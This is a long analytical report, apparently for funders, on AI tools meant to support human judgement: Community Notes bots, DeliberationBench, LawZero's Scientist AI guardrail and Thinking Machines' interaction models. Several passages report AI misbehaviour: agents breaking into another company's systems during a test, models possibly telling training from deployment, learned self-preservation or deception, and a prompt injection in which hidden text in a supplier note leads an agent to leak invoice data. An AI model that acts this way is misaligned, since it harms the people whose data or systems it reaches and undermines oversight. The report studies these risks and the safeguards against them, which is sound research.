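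That is good evidence that the money made Young's program possible, but others were about to build similar ones. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, X opened the system to automated writers in July 2025, the month the fellowship began. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 24 active AI accounts had written 31,464 notes by March 2026. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reported that X had also begun testing a feature in which its own AI drafts a note for volunteers to improve. Even without the grant, the first AI note would probably have appeared within a few months. Forethought's worry about the market came true here in less than a year, although hobbyists and researchers did much of the building.

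The idea itself seems to have been good. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes in R Street's data and 8.9% of the human ones. Most notes never got enough ratings for a verdict, but among those that did, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes. These figures cover all the AI writers, whose operators X doesn't identify, so they can't show how well Young's performed. They also measure whether raters found a note helpful, not whether it made readers' beliefs more accurate.

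It is also unclear whether AI notes keep people doing the work. Through March 2026, volunteers wrote about as many notes each month as before, so the AI notes appeared to add to theirs. But Indicator found that in the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes on display. People still rate the notes, though if the trend continues, volunteers who used to research claims and write corrections may mostly approve or reject what a program has written, much like someone supervising an agent.

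Another fellow built Deep Future, an agent for scenario planning, which means preparing for several possible futures instead of predicting one. The developer's own account, Squishy Computer's *Deep Future*, gives the example of someone who reads a news story about rare-earth minerals. The agent researches supply chains and the forces acting on them, then produces several scenarios, early warning signs and possible strategies. It does in fifteen minutes what would take people several days.

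Deep Future's developer called the early results promising but "not as good as an experienced facilitator", and opened a waitlist while working with a few partners. There is no public data on how many people use the tool or whether it has improved anyone's plans. Unless the partners have seen unpublished benefits, a funder should count it as a prototype that hasn't yet succeeded.

Deep Future can guide a planner through choosing a question and identifying the forces behind it, which leaves the planner in charge. But the planner can also ask for an analysis, wait, and read the result.

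Outright failures are harder to trace because people rarely announce that they have abandoned a prototype. The best-documented projects are therefore probably better than the average project FLF funded. One of them, DeliberationBench, produced a measurement rather than a tool and is the fellowship's strongest piece of research. It also had a second funder, with a much smaller budget per project than FLF.

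### Smaller grants for the same purpose

That funder was the Cosmos Institute, which supports philosophically minded AI builders and runs a fast-grant programme with FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. The institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* announced a second round of awards worth $1,000 to $10,000, with 90 days to build a prototype. It lists 20 projects, including some from a related general track. If each received one award, the round cost at most $200,000, equal to four to eight FLF stipends.

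Several of these projects are closer to augmentation tools than Deep Future is. Bridge is a search engine for evidence and counter-claims. Proposit encourages people to question themselves as they develop an argument, and Mirai uses an AI version of the user's voice to challenge their assumptions. By then the programme had backed more than 100 projects.

Small awards make sense when nobody knows which ideas are good and the builders already have an income. Many of Cosmos's winners were academics or students, who can build something over a few months without giving up a salary. FLF's stipends could pay people to work on a project full time. Neither programme's awards are large enough to sustain a product for long, so both rely on others to fund the projects that succeed. DeliberationBench combined money from FLF, Cosmos and FIRE with a grant from the Institute for Humane Studies, and it is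 impossible to say which funder deserves the credit.

### Whether such tools improve judgement

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) chose deliberative polls as a fair standard for telling good AI influence from bad. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the same survey again. If conversations with an AI move people's views in the same direction as the poll does, that is some reassurance that the AI is informing them rather than manipulating them.

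The team recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of six leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic from one of four earlier deliberative polls, such as tax reform or voting rules. The rest talked to the model about travel. Everyone rated the relevant proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The team had preregistered its main analysis.

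About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the 65 proposals, opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, on American politics (p = 0.02) and chatbot regulation (p = 0.01). The team found no such association among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the topic seems to be responsible.

However, the AI conversations didn't bring people closer together. In the polls on American politics, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points. After the conversations it was 0.03 points wider, a change indistinguishable from zero. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt suggest in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that the models may have agreed too readily with whoever they were talking to.

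The result is encouraging about ordinary chatbots, but if a standard model already moves opinion in roughly the direction that careful discussion does, a purpose-built tool has to do better to justify a grant. One way it might do better is by narrowing partisan gaps, since a tool like Bridge could show people the opposing case before they see flattering answers from the model.

But the experiment doesn't show that anyone's judgement improved. Whether the minimum wage should rise has no correct answer, and Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments. They want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether people come to believe true information. They plan to check each new model cheaply with simulated users, and to run a human experiment only when the simulation gives an unusual result.

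*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), an experiment on hiring decisions, comes closer to testing judgement. It compared people who saw only an AI's conclusion with people who also saw brief or extensive reasoning. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers made the group without reasoning wait as long as the group with the brief version. Seeing the reasoning increased people's trust in the AI but crowded out knowledge that only they had. For example, a manager might know something about a candidate that isn't in the file, but give it too little weight after reading the AI's fluent argument.

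This is a problem for any tool that tries to keep people in charge by showing them how the AI reached its answer. The display can make the work easier to check but still leave the user's knowledge out of the decision. Asking for the user's view first might help, as it might with an agent's plan, but a reasoning tool's builders would have to test that.

They could borrow a design from *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which human raters used different versions of an AI assistant to help judge whether sentences were factually correct. The study used sentences on which the AI was less confident and performed significantly worse than the raters. Help is riskiest in such cases because a rater may defer to a wrong verdict. It could still be useful, since the assistant also supplied search results and verified quotations that the rater could assess independently. Giving some people only the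 evidence and others the evidence with a verdict would show a funder which part of a tool improves accuracy and which part only invites deference.

A trial like that probably can't be done with a $10,000 award and a 90-day deadline. *Request for proposals AI for forecasting and sound reasoning*, which stayed open until at least 30 January 2026, offered larger grants for this work, from $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. A funder giving that much could reasonably require a test of users' accuracy with and without the tool before paying the final instalment.

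## LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, wants to build a powerful AI that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, whose Turing Award-winning research on neural networks helped make today's AI models possible, launched it in June 2025. LawZero also intends its system, Scientist AI, to serve as a guardrail for ordinary agents, so a grant to LawZero pays partly for an alternative to agents and partly for oversight of them.

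### From donors to governments

According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Backers included the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, and Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. In August 2025 the Gates Foundation added a grant of undisclosed size for safety benchmarks and algorithms. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero's total funding had passed US$35 million, about four times what Ought received in grants in total.

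Other support followed, including a grant from the Alignment Project, an international research fund. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the formal safety case for Scientist AI, acknowledges support from Coefficient Giving, which had funded Ought under its earlier name. LawZero (2026) reports that Nvidia donated computing in July 2026 to train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components.

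LawZero's largest commitment came in September 2026, when the governments of Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, roughly six times what it had raised by August 2025. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec* reports that Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million. According to LawZero (2026), the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing centre in Canada.

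At the launch, Bengio said that LawZero would first demonstrate its method, then ask donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. If the early donations made the government funding possible, each donated dollar had a lot of leverage. But Bengio's reputation might have attracted the governments anyway. The ministers who announced the funding also spoke of jobs and technological sovereignty, which have little to do with the work earlier donors paid for.

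A new donor is in a different position from those of 2025, because another $1 million would add only about half a percent to the public commitment. The money would probably do more good funding something that LawZero or its government backers wouldn't choose to fund, such as an independent test. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes that LawZero became a nonprofit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressure. Its protection from government pressure is weaker now that two governments have promised most of its money.

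### How it is meant to work

LawZero believes ordinary training can give AI systems goals that nobody chose. Developers first train a language model to continue human text, so it may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward it for answers people like, which can teach it to flatter or deceive.

LawZero's first change is to the training data. Software would label each record either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as something that somebody said. For example, the training data would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, and the system would work out separately whether the claim is true. It could then learn from human writing without treating every statement as true or imitating the people who wrote it. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for this labelling but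 don't yet supply a finished algorithm.

The second change is to how the system reaches an answer. One component, the Explainer, proposes hypotheses, and another, the Predictor, estimates how probable they are. Suppose two papers claim that a drug works, and a researcher asks whether a large trial of it will succeed. The Explainer has to include "the drug works" among its hypotheses, and it might add that the papers' authors had a financial interest in saying so. If the Predictor estimates a 70% chance that the drug works, and the trial would succeed 80% of the time if the drug works and 10% if it doesn't, the answer is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%.

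The researcher can see the hypothesis behind the 59% and dispute the 70%. This resembles Elicit's design, and it partly meets Elicit's stricter standard of transparency because the displayed probabilities are the ones that produce the answer. The Predictor can also give a quick estimate without the Explainer, but then the researcher has no such reasoning to inspect.

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a neutral starting view and all the training data. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if this is its only target. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data or computing power.

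The third change is that training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. Suppose depositors would withdraw their money if a public forecast gave their bank a 90% chance of failing, but would stay calm if the forecast were 5%. Either forecast would be accurate once published. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts might learn to publish whichever one was easier to make come true. Scientist AI would predict what would follow from publishing each forecast, but its training wouldn't favour either outcome. Separate code, called the scaffold, would choose which forecast to publish using written rules, such as preferring the less harmful one.

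LawZero calls this property consequence invariance. It also forbids developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor based on what happened after release. Most software companies do this when they keep the version customers prefer. If LawZero or a commercial partner wanted to sell the Predictor, it would have to give up one of the most common ways of improving a product.

### The safety case

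The safety case asks how likely this training is to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Its designers first name a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of that event by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering at all. Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound that holds at every stage of training:

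**Chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R**

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of Predictors with similar training error, measured before training, when their settings are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training could increase a group's share of dangerous Predictors. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

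The proof takes only a few lines if *C* is assumed to be finite, so the strength of the case depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Nobody can calculate either directly. The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would require many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that fails on 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

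Bengio and colleagues offer that number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example may make the danger look more remote than it is, because a neural network's errors often share a cause. A Predictor that failed to recognise slow manipulation as harmful could misjudge most of the 10,000 messages. They accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare and don't expect training to favour it.

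| Assumption | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Training contains no signal from the effects of answers | Developers can design for this, but outsiders can't confirm it from the system's answers alone |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare among those with similar training error (small *R*) | A geometric argument; a search could disprove it but not prove it |
| Training doesn't make them much more common (small *C*) | An informal argument that training has no reason to seek them out |
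| Nobody has rigged the starting view or the data | The analysis leaves out deliberate attacks of this kind |
| A perfectly honest Predictor behind the guardrail would be safe enough | Developers have to check this for each use |

The case covers only the danger that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. It leaves out deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor, mistakes caused by too little data or computing, agents that developers build on top of the Predictor, hostile prompts, and interactions between several Predictors.

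The safety case doesn't cover honest mistakes, which is its most important omission for anyone who wants a guardrail soon. An honest Predictor could misjudge what a user had agreed to, as Claude Code's classifier sometimes does. A buyer therefore can't tell from the safety case whether Scientist AI would block more dangerous commands than that classifier.

### One email through the guardrail

In the invoice example from the approval-screen experiment, hidden text in a supplier's note led an agent to propose emailing report.csv, a file of raw invoice rows, to an auditor who should get only totals. The example below applies the safety case's rule to that proposed action, using invented numbers.

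The scaffold holds the email and gives the Predictor the bookkeeper's instruction and the record of the agent's earlier steps. The supplier's note is labelled as written by the supplier, so its hidden text should not act as a command to the Predictor. The Explainer proposes that report.csv contains raw invoice rows, and the Predictor assigns this a 90% probability.

The guardrail then compares the chance that the auditor receives data the bookkeeper meant to withhold, with and without the email. The chance is 90% if the email goes out and 1% if it doesn't, since the data might still leak some other way. Sending the email therefore raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:1, a factor of 891. The rule uses the natural logarithm of this factor, 6.8. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail blocks the email, and the scaffold tells the agent to rebuild the file or asks the bookkeeper what to do. If the file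 had contained only totals and the chance had risen from 1% to 1.5%, the result would have been 0.4 and the email would have gone out.

Because the rule measures relative odds, one threshold won't suit every kind of harm. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block an action that raised a risk from one in a million to three in a million, but allow one that raised a risk from 50% to 70%. Designers would have to set a stricter limit for common harms and decide how much tiny increases in each rare harm's risk matter. An agent could also do damage through a series of actions that each stay below the limit. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving it a total risk budget, but leave the details to future work.

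This guardrail would also need to account for what the user wants. Sending raw invoices to an auditor is often acceptable, and it counts as a harm here only because the bookkeeper said otherwise. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the Predictor estimate an action's benefits as well as its harms, and that developers add independent checks around it. That would help when blocking an action itself causes harm, such as stopping a payment on the day it is due.

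### Which use comes first

LawZero has pursued both uses from early on. When the Gates Foundation made its grant, LawZero (2025) said that Scientist AI could provide guardrails and also help with scientific research and drug discovery. In research, it would suggest hypotheses and estimate their probability, and the scientist would decide what to test. This would make it an augmentation tool, at least for scientists who examined the hypotheses instead of just accepting the most probable one.

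The guardrail is nearer to release. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that the system will first be used to monitor agents such as Claude and Gemini. Bengio has also moved LawZero's research towards goals that could have an impact sooner. In CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he says he now thinks things could go wrong earlier than he had expected, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

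Starting with the guardrail makes sense if dangerous agents are already in use, but it doesn't solve the main problem Bengio describes. He compares today's AI training to rewarding drivers for arriving early and then placing speed detectors along the highway. Drivers learn where the detectors are, and clever ones might hack them. A Scientist AI guardrail on Claude would improve detection without changing Claude's incentives. Bengio's own solution is to train AI that behaves well whether or not it is monitored, which means getting other developers to adopt LawZero's method or competing with their models.

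A guardrail would also do little for human-led use, because it would take over decisions that a user might otherwise make in a permission prompt, as Claude Code's auto mode already does. LawZero's first product therefore belongs with a funder's oversight grants. Its independence could be an advantage over the guardrails that agent makers build themselves, since customers might prefer a check that the agent's developer didn't train and that shares no hidden goals with the agent. LawZero would still need either the developer to let the guardrail see and stop the agent's actions or customers to run their agents through it.

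### What LawZero has shown so far

The safety case contains no experiments. One experiment in LawZero's list of research tested existing open models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, not Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity in one of two ways and asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could detect and locate the disturbances, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn to tell the two kinds apart. Developers use one kind of disturbance in training and sometimes use the other when a model is running, so a model might be able to tell whether it is in training. This adds to the concern that AI systems behave differently when they are being trained or tested.

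LawZero's computing agreements suggest that it is preparing for much larger experiments. In a useful one, researchers would train two guardrails of the same size, with the same data and computing budget, one in the ordinary way and one with LawZero's method. They could then plant dangerous actions among ordinary ones and compare how many each guardrail caught, how many harmless actions it blocked and what each check cost. If LawZero's version did no better, the case for it would rest entirely on dangers that such a test can't detect, such as a guardrail cooperating with the agent it is meant to check.

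Bengio and colleagues say that researchers could also fine-tune an existing language model with LawZero's method to see whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately. That would provide evidence quickly and fairly cheaply. But the Predictor in the safety case doesn't start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. The safety case therefore wouldn't cover the product LawZero demonstrates in 2027 if it turned out to be a fine-tuned version of an existing language model.

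### Can it compete, and will it stay free of goals?

The most practical objection is cost. Bengio told interviewers at the launch that a guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero would then have to train a better Predictor every time commercial agents improved, and even C$300 million may not fund that for long. Bengio's answer was to prove the method first and raise the larger sum afterwards, and the government money shows that this can work at least once. Many uses may also not need a guardrail as smart as the agent. Recognising that a command would delete a database takes much less skill than writing the software that uses it, although a subtle cyberattack could get past a weaker guardrail.

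The design may also require more computing for each answer, because the system can improve an estimate by having the Explainer propose several sets of hypotheses and averaging the results. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor could match an ordinary language model's predictive ability with the same data and computing, but they describe this as an engineering requirement that they haven't yet verified.

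A deeper objection is that a system could develop goals just by getting very good at prediction. A system with the goal of predicting accurately might try to make the world more predictable, or gather more resources to compute its answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training rewards the Predictor only for better explaining a fixed set of past data, so it would get no reward for changing the world to suit its forecasts or for trying to influence the data its successors will learn from.

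This reply is convincing about what training rewards, but a network can also acquire habits that nobody rewarded. A hidden goal might form inside the Predictor and survive because it rarely affects the answers that training checks. Bengio and colleagues rely on the argument that such Predictors are rare. They add that a Predictor pursuing a hidden goal would have to reveal it in its stated hypotheses or make a pattern of errors that increases its training error. They concede that a network may represent things internally that never appear in those hypotheses. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and LawZero has solved only part of it.

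The remaining objection is that an AI without agency won't be useful enough. Commercial agents can search the web, run experiments and adjust their plans, and customers may not want a system that only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can do these things for the Predictor. For example, it could search a database, label the results and give them to the Predictor as evidence. Programmers would write down the scaffold's goals, so people could inspect them, whereas nobody can read an ordinary agent's goals from its trained network.

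That distinction holds only while the scaffold is simple. The safety case allows a scaffold to get plans from an ordinary, untrusted agent and use the Predictor to check them. The whole system would then be an agent with a guardrail, and people would again have to trust the check more than the planner. Training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would go further, and Bengio and colleagues say it would bring back the pressure they set out to remove.

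LawZero is nevertheless moving toward agents. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as "precisely the directions of current research". This brings LawZero's future products closer to commercial agents in function, though they could still differ in how they are trained and where their goals are kept. LawZero would need a new safety case to establish whether those differences make them safer, because the present one covers only the Predictor.

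## Thinking Machines and interaction models

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The company sought money from investors, whereas LawZero sought government funding to build its alternative to ordinary agents. In May 2026, Thinking Machines previewed an "interaction model" that listens, watches and talks while the user works, and presented it as a way to keep people involved in what AI does. Foundations have less reason to fund this kind of work if investors will pay for it.

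### Why people drop out of the work

Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* argues that AI developers have focused on what a model can do alone. In most real work, people can't specify everything they want at the start, so they get better results if they can clarify and give feedback along the way. An ordinary chatbot makes this slow because it takes in nothing new while it writes and does nothing while the user types. The company compares this to settling a crucial disagreement by email, and says the work still needs people but "the interface has no room for them".

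Most live voice products put extra software around an ordinary model to guess when the user has finished speaking. Thinking Machines expects such hand-built parts to fall behind as models improve, so it trains the model itself to handle timing and interruptions. It also expects larger models to be better collaborators, but it has published results for only one size and says its larger models are too slow for live use.

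The diagnosis is only partly convincing. The company quotes a model card, the technical document that accompanies a model, in which another developer wrote that the benefits were less clear when people worked with the model hands-on and that some found it too slow. That supports the complaint about waiting. But many Claude Code users gave up plenty of chances to intervene by turning off the checks or approving actions automatically. A better interface could bring back people who left because taking part was tedious, but it would do less for those who just want the job done.

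### Correcting work while it is under way

Suppose a librarian needs a chart of monthly visits for a council meeting and asks for it aloud. The interaction model passes the request, along with the whole conversation so far, to a second model that works in the background. The second model collects the figures and starts on the chart while the interaction model continues the conversation with the librarian.

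The interaction model works in slices of 200 milliseconds. In each slice it takes in sound, video or text and produces output, which can be silence, so it doesn't need to decide when the librarian's turn has ended. When it mentions that visits fell sharply in the spring, she cuts in, "We were closed for repairs then." Her remark lasts about two seconds, or ten slices, and the model can stop talking or change what it is saying before she finishes.

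The two models share the same context, so the one making the chart can use her correction to mark the closure. The interaction model brings the results into the conversation as they arrive, at a moment that suits what she is doing. With an ordinary agent, she might not have discovered the problem until the chart was finished.

The background model is an agent: it plans, searches and uses tools. So the librarian is still supervising an agent, but through another model that selects what she hears and when. She could explain the fall in visits only because the interaction model reported it. If the agent had filled a missing month with an estimate and the interaction model had left that out, she wouldn't have known to correct it, much as most of Magentic-UI's users missed a guessed ticket price. Speech could make such omissions harder to catch, because she can't look back over a spoken summary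 unless the model also puts it on the screen.

The company also treats steering an agent during a long task as an open research problem. It says the live model can handle short and medium conversations, but very long ones still need careful management because sound and video accumulate quickly. This seriously limits oversight, since agents can work for hours.

Some of the company's other examples are closer to human-led use. A programmer could write the code herself and ask the model only to flag bugs as it sees them. But The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* points out that the light processing of images, which saves time, could make it harder for the model to read fine details such as text. If the model flags bugs too soon, she might also get less practice finding them herself, and the assisted programmers in Anthropic's trial fell furthest behind in debugging.

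### What the tests measured

The preview model, TML-Interaction-Small, has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time. The table compares it with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. "Fast" means the rival model did minimal reasoning before it answered.

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-Realtime-2, fast | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, fast | GPT-Realtime-2, strongest reasoning reported |
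|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond (FD-bench v1; lower is better) | 0.40 s | 1.18 s | 0.57 s | 1.63 s |
| Handling interruptions and other speech (FD-bench v1.5) | 77.8 | 46.8 | 54.3 | 47.8 |
| Following instructions in spoken conversation (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4% | 37.6% | 26.8% | 48.5% |
| Spoken reasoning problems (BigBench Audio) | 75.7% alone, 96.5% with the background model | 71.8% | 71.3% | 96.6% |
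| Spoken questions about a video (QIVD) | 54.0% | 57.5% | 54.7% | 58.2% |

Thinking Machines' clearest lead is on FD-bench v1.5, which plays recorded audio to a model and checks whether it responds properly when someone interrupts, murmurs agreement, talks to another person or speaks in the background. The fast OpenAI and Google models all scored between 46.8 and 54.3, including OpenAI's older GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 48.3. The lead in speed matters less, because responding 0.17 seconds faster than Gemini is pleasant in conversation but unlikely to improve anyone's judgement.

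The interaction model did worse than some rivals on reasoning. GPT-Realtime-2 beat it on Audio MultiChallenge when given time to reason, and several rivals answered more questions about videos correctly. On BigBench Audio, the interaction model nearly matched the best score with the background model's help, but scored about 21 points lower without it. Much of the system's usefulness for difficult work therefore comes from the background model rather than the model that talks to the user.

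Thinking Machines also tested abilities that existing benchmarks miss. One test asks a model to remind someone to breathe in and out every four seconds, and another asks it to count repetitions of an exercise in a video. The company reports that rival models stayed silent or gave wrong answers. A commercial voice model might agree to count push-ups and then say nothing, because it responds only when it hears a sound. These are real differences in what the models can do, but the company designed or adapted the tests around abilities it had built into its own model.

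Thinking Machines also chose the other benchmarks and reported its own model's scores. For two of these benchmarks, it took the rivals' scores from outside organisations, Scale AI and Artificial Analysis, which makes those comparisons somewhat more trustworthy.

Independent testers could repeat all of this and still not learn whether the model helps people, because none of the reported benchmarks has a person working with it. The recorded speaker in FD-bench v1.5 can't react to what the model says or notice its mistakes. A model could score 100 while its users accept more wrong answers than before, because the conversation flows so smoothly that they rarely stop to check.

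### Investors, products and rivals

Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had a product. The $2 billion is more than 200 times what philanthropists gave Ought. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* lists Nvidia, AMD, Cisco and the trading firm Jane Street among the investors. In March 2026, the company announced a further "significant investment" from Nvidia and a plan to deploy at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's computing systems (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026).

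By September the company was seeking more money at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, put the amount under discussion at $5 billion to $6 billion. *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) reported that a $5 billion round led by the venture firm Accel was due to close in November, though both companies declined to comment. No completed deal seems to have been announced by December.

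These sums are weak evidence that investors want human-led AI. The first investors backed a famous team before it had released anything, and their money also pays for other products. Nvidia supplies the company's chips, so it has its own reason to help the company grow.

The first of those products was Tinker, a service for adapting existing AI models to particular tasks. The company released it in October 2025 and, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, opened it to everyone that December. One user, the forecasting firm Mantic, describes how it trains models in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. In July 2026 the company released Inkling, a general model that anyone can download and modify. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) states the company's mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment".

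Thinking Machines had criticised its rivals for putting autonomy first, but its next generation of models moved further towards autonomy. The company trained Inkling 2 Small, released in November, on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. The model can't process sound, and the company acknowledges that it isn't fully optimised for conversation. An open model that people can adapt may still give them more control than a closed one, and better agents could eventually work behind the interaction model.

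In May the company promised a limited preview of the interaction model within months and a wider release later in 2026. The wider release doesn't seem to have happened by December, so the product that best represents the company's case for collaboration had probably reached very few people. There is no public count of its users.

Large developers brought similar technology to far more users. Semafor's *Thinking Machines previews ‘interaction models’* had warned that they could easily follow. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that OpenAI released GPT-Live to both free and paying ChatGPT users about two months after the preview. GPT-Live also passes harder work to a background model. At launch it couldn't use video or see the user's screen, so it couldn't watch someone write code. OpenAI had probably started work on it before May, so Thinking Machines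 may have had little influence on its release. If a foundation had paid for a live voice model that spring, most of the benefit would have lasted only a couple of months.

OpenAI's evidence about users has the same gap. People preferred GPT-Live to the previous voice mode in 75.7% of comparisons, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Live Letting AI Speak And Listen Together* explains that they were rating pleasantness and conversational flow. Those qualities could make people more willing to stay involved or to trust a wrong answer. Republic World's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Live* reports that OpenAI expanded its safety tests to cover problems such as emotional dependence. That is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't show whether users make better decisions.

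Some companies use "human" to mean that the AI seems like a person. Tavus, which makes live video avatars, calls its Griffin system a "Human Interaction Model". According to AI Central's *Quality Has Been Solved*, 26 of 54 people in Tavus's own study believed after a one-minute video call that they had spoken to a real person, compared with one of 41 for its previous system. Thinking Machines at least tests whether its model responds to what the user is doing. In Tavus's test, success means that users mistake the AI for a person, which seems a poor basis for careful oversight. A funder should ask any company that calls its product human-centred what the product helps its users do better.

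### Measuring the benefit to people

With this much private money available, a $1 million grant to build another interaction model would add almost nothing. Philanthropists could do more by funding research on whether these models help people think, and under what conditions.

Thinking Machines Lab has offered to fund some outside research. Its *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) invited applications by 19 June for several grants of $100,000, each with $25,000 in Tinker credits. The suggested topics include independent tests of live interaction, ways for AI to explain its work so that people understand it, and live steering of agents. A foundation that paid for another test of how models handle interruptions might only replace the company's money. But a researcher who relies on the company for funding would find it hard to report that live interaction doesn't help people, so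 studies of that question need a separate funder.

An outside team could run a trial without waiting for Thinking Machines to release its model. In September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced developer access to GPT-Live. IlSoftware.it's *OpenAI lancia le API per le conversazioni vocali con GPT-Live-1* (2026) explains that developers can still have the model take separate turns and can choose which model works in the background. Researchers could give two groups the same voice model and agent, but let only one group talk while the AI is talking. As in a trial of a hybrid, they could plant an error in the agent's results and later test everyone without AI.

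If 50% of people caught the error when they had to take turns and 60% caught it in live conversation, the study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paying participants $30 each would cost roughly $23,000, so even with staff and computing costs, the study might fit within a grant the size of the company's own. A third group that typed its messages would show whether speech makes errors easier or harder to catch.

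Developers might adopt such a measure, since Thinking Machines Lab says existing benchmarks are inadequate and asks outsiders to contribute new ones. The main obstacle is cost. A company can cheaply replay recordings to every new model, but a test of human benefit needs new participants each time. A funder would probably have to keep paying for these tests until customers started asking for the results.

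## The Alignment Project and the money around it

The value of any new grant depends on what governments, foundations and AI companies already pay for. The UK-led Alignment Project, one of the larger public funds, has divided £27 million among about 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Much of this research is about how to supervise or redesign AI, but little of it would change what an ordinary user sees.

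### Sixty projects from more than 800 applications

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged the full proposals. AISI announced 60 winners in February 2026. By then, OpenAI, Microsoft and other new backers had brought the total to £27 million.

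OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million). It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it had no influence on the selection and that its money let AISI fund more of the proposals AISI had already vetted. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average award was £450,000, so OpenAI paid for about 12 of them. This shows unusually clearly what the contribution added, although AISI might have found another backer.

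Another 41 shortlisted proposals got no funding. At the same average grant size, a donor with $1 million could have funded one or two of them. The reviewers presumably liked these less than the winners, but the donor could have relied on expert assessments and spent almost no effort finding proposals.

That opportunity may have passed. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round in the summer of 2026. By mid-August, the UK AI Security Institute said in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. No second round seems to have opened by December.

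AISI's smaller Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* tells applicants to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Few funders ask so directly whether the work would happen without them. But applicants have a strong incentive to say that their work depends on the grant, so a funder would still need to check what else could pay for it.

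### What the awards pay for

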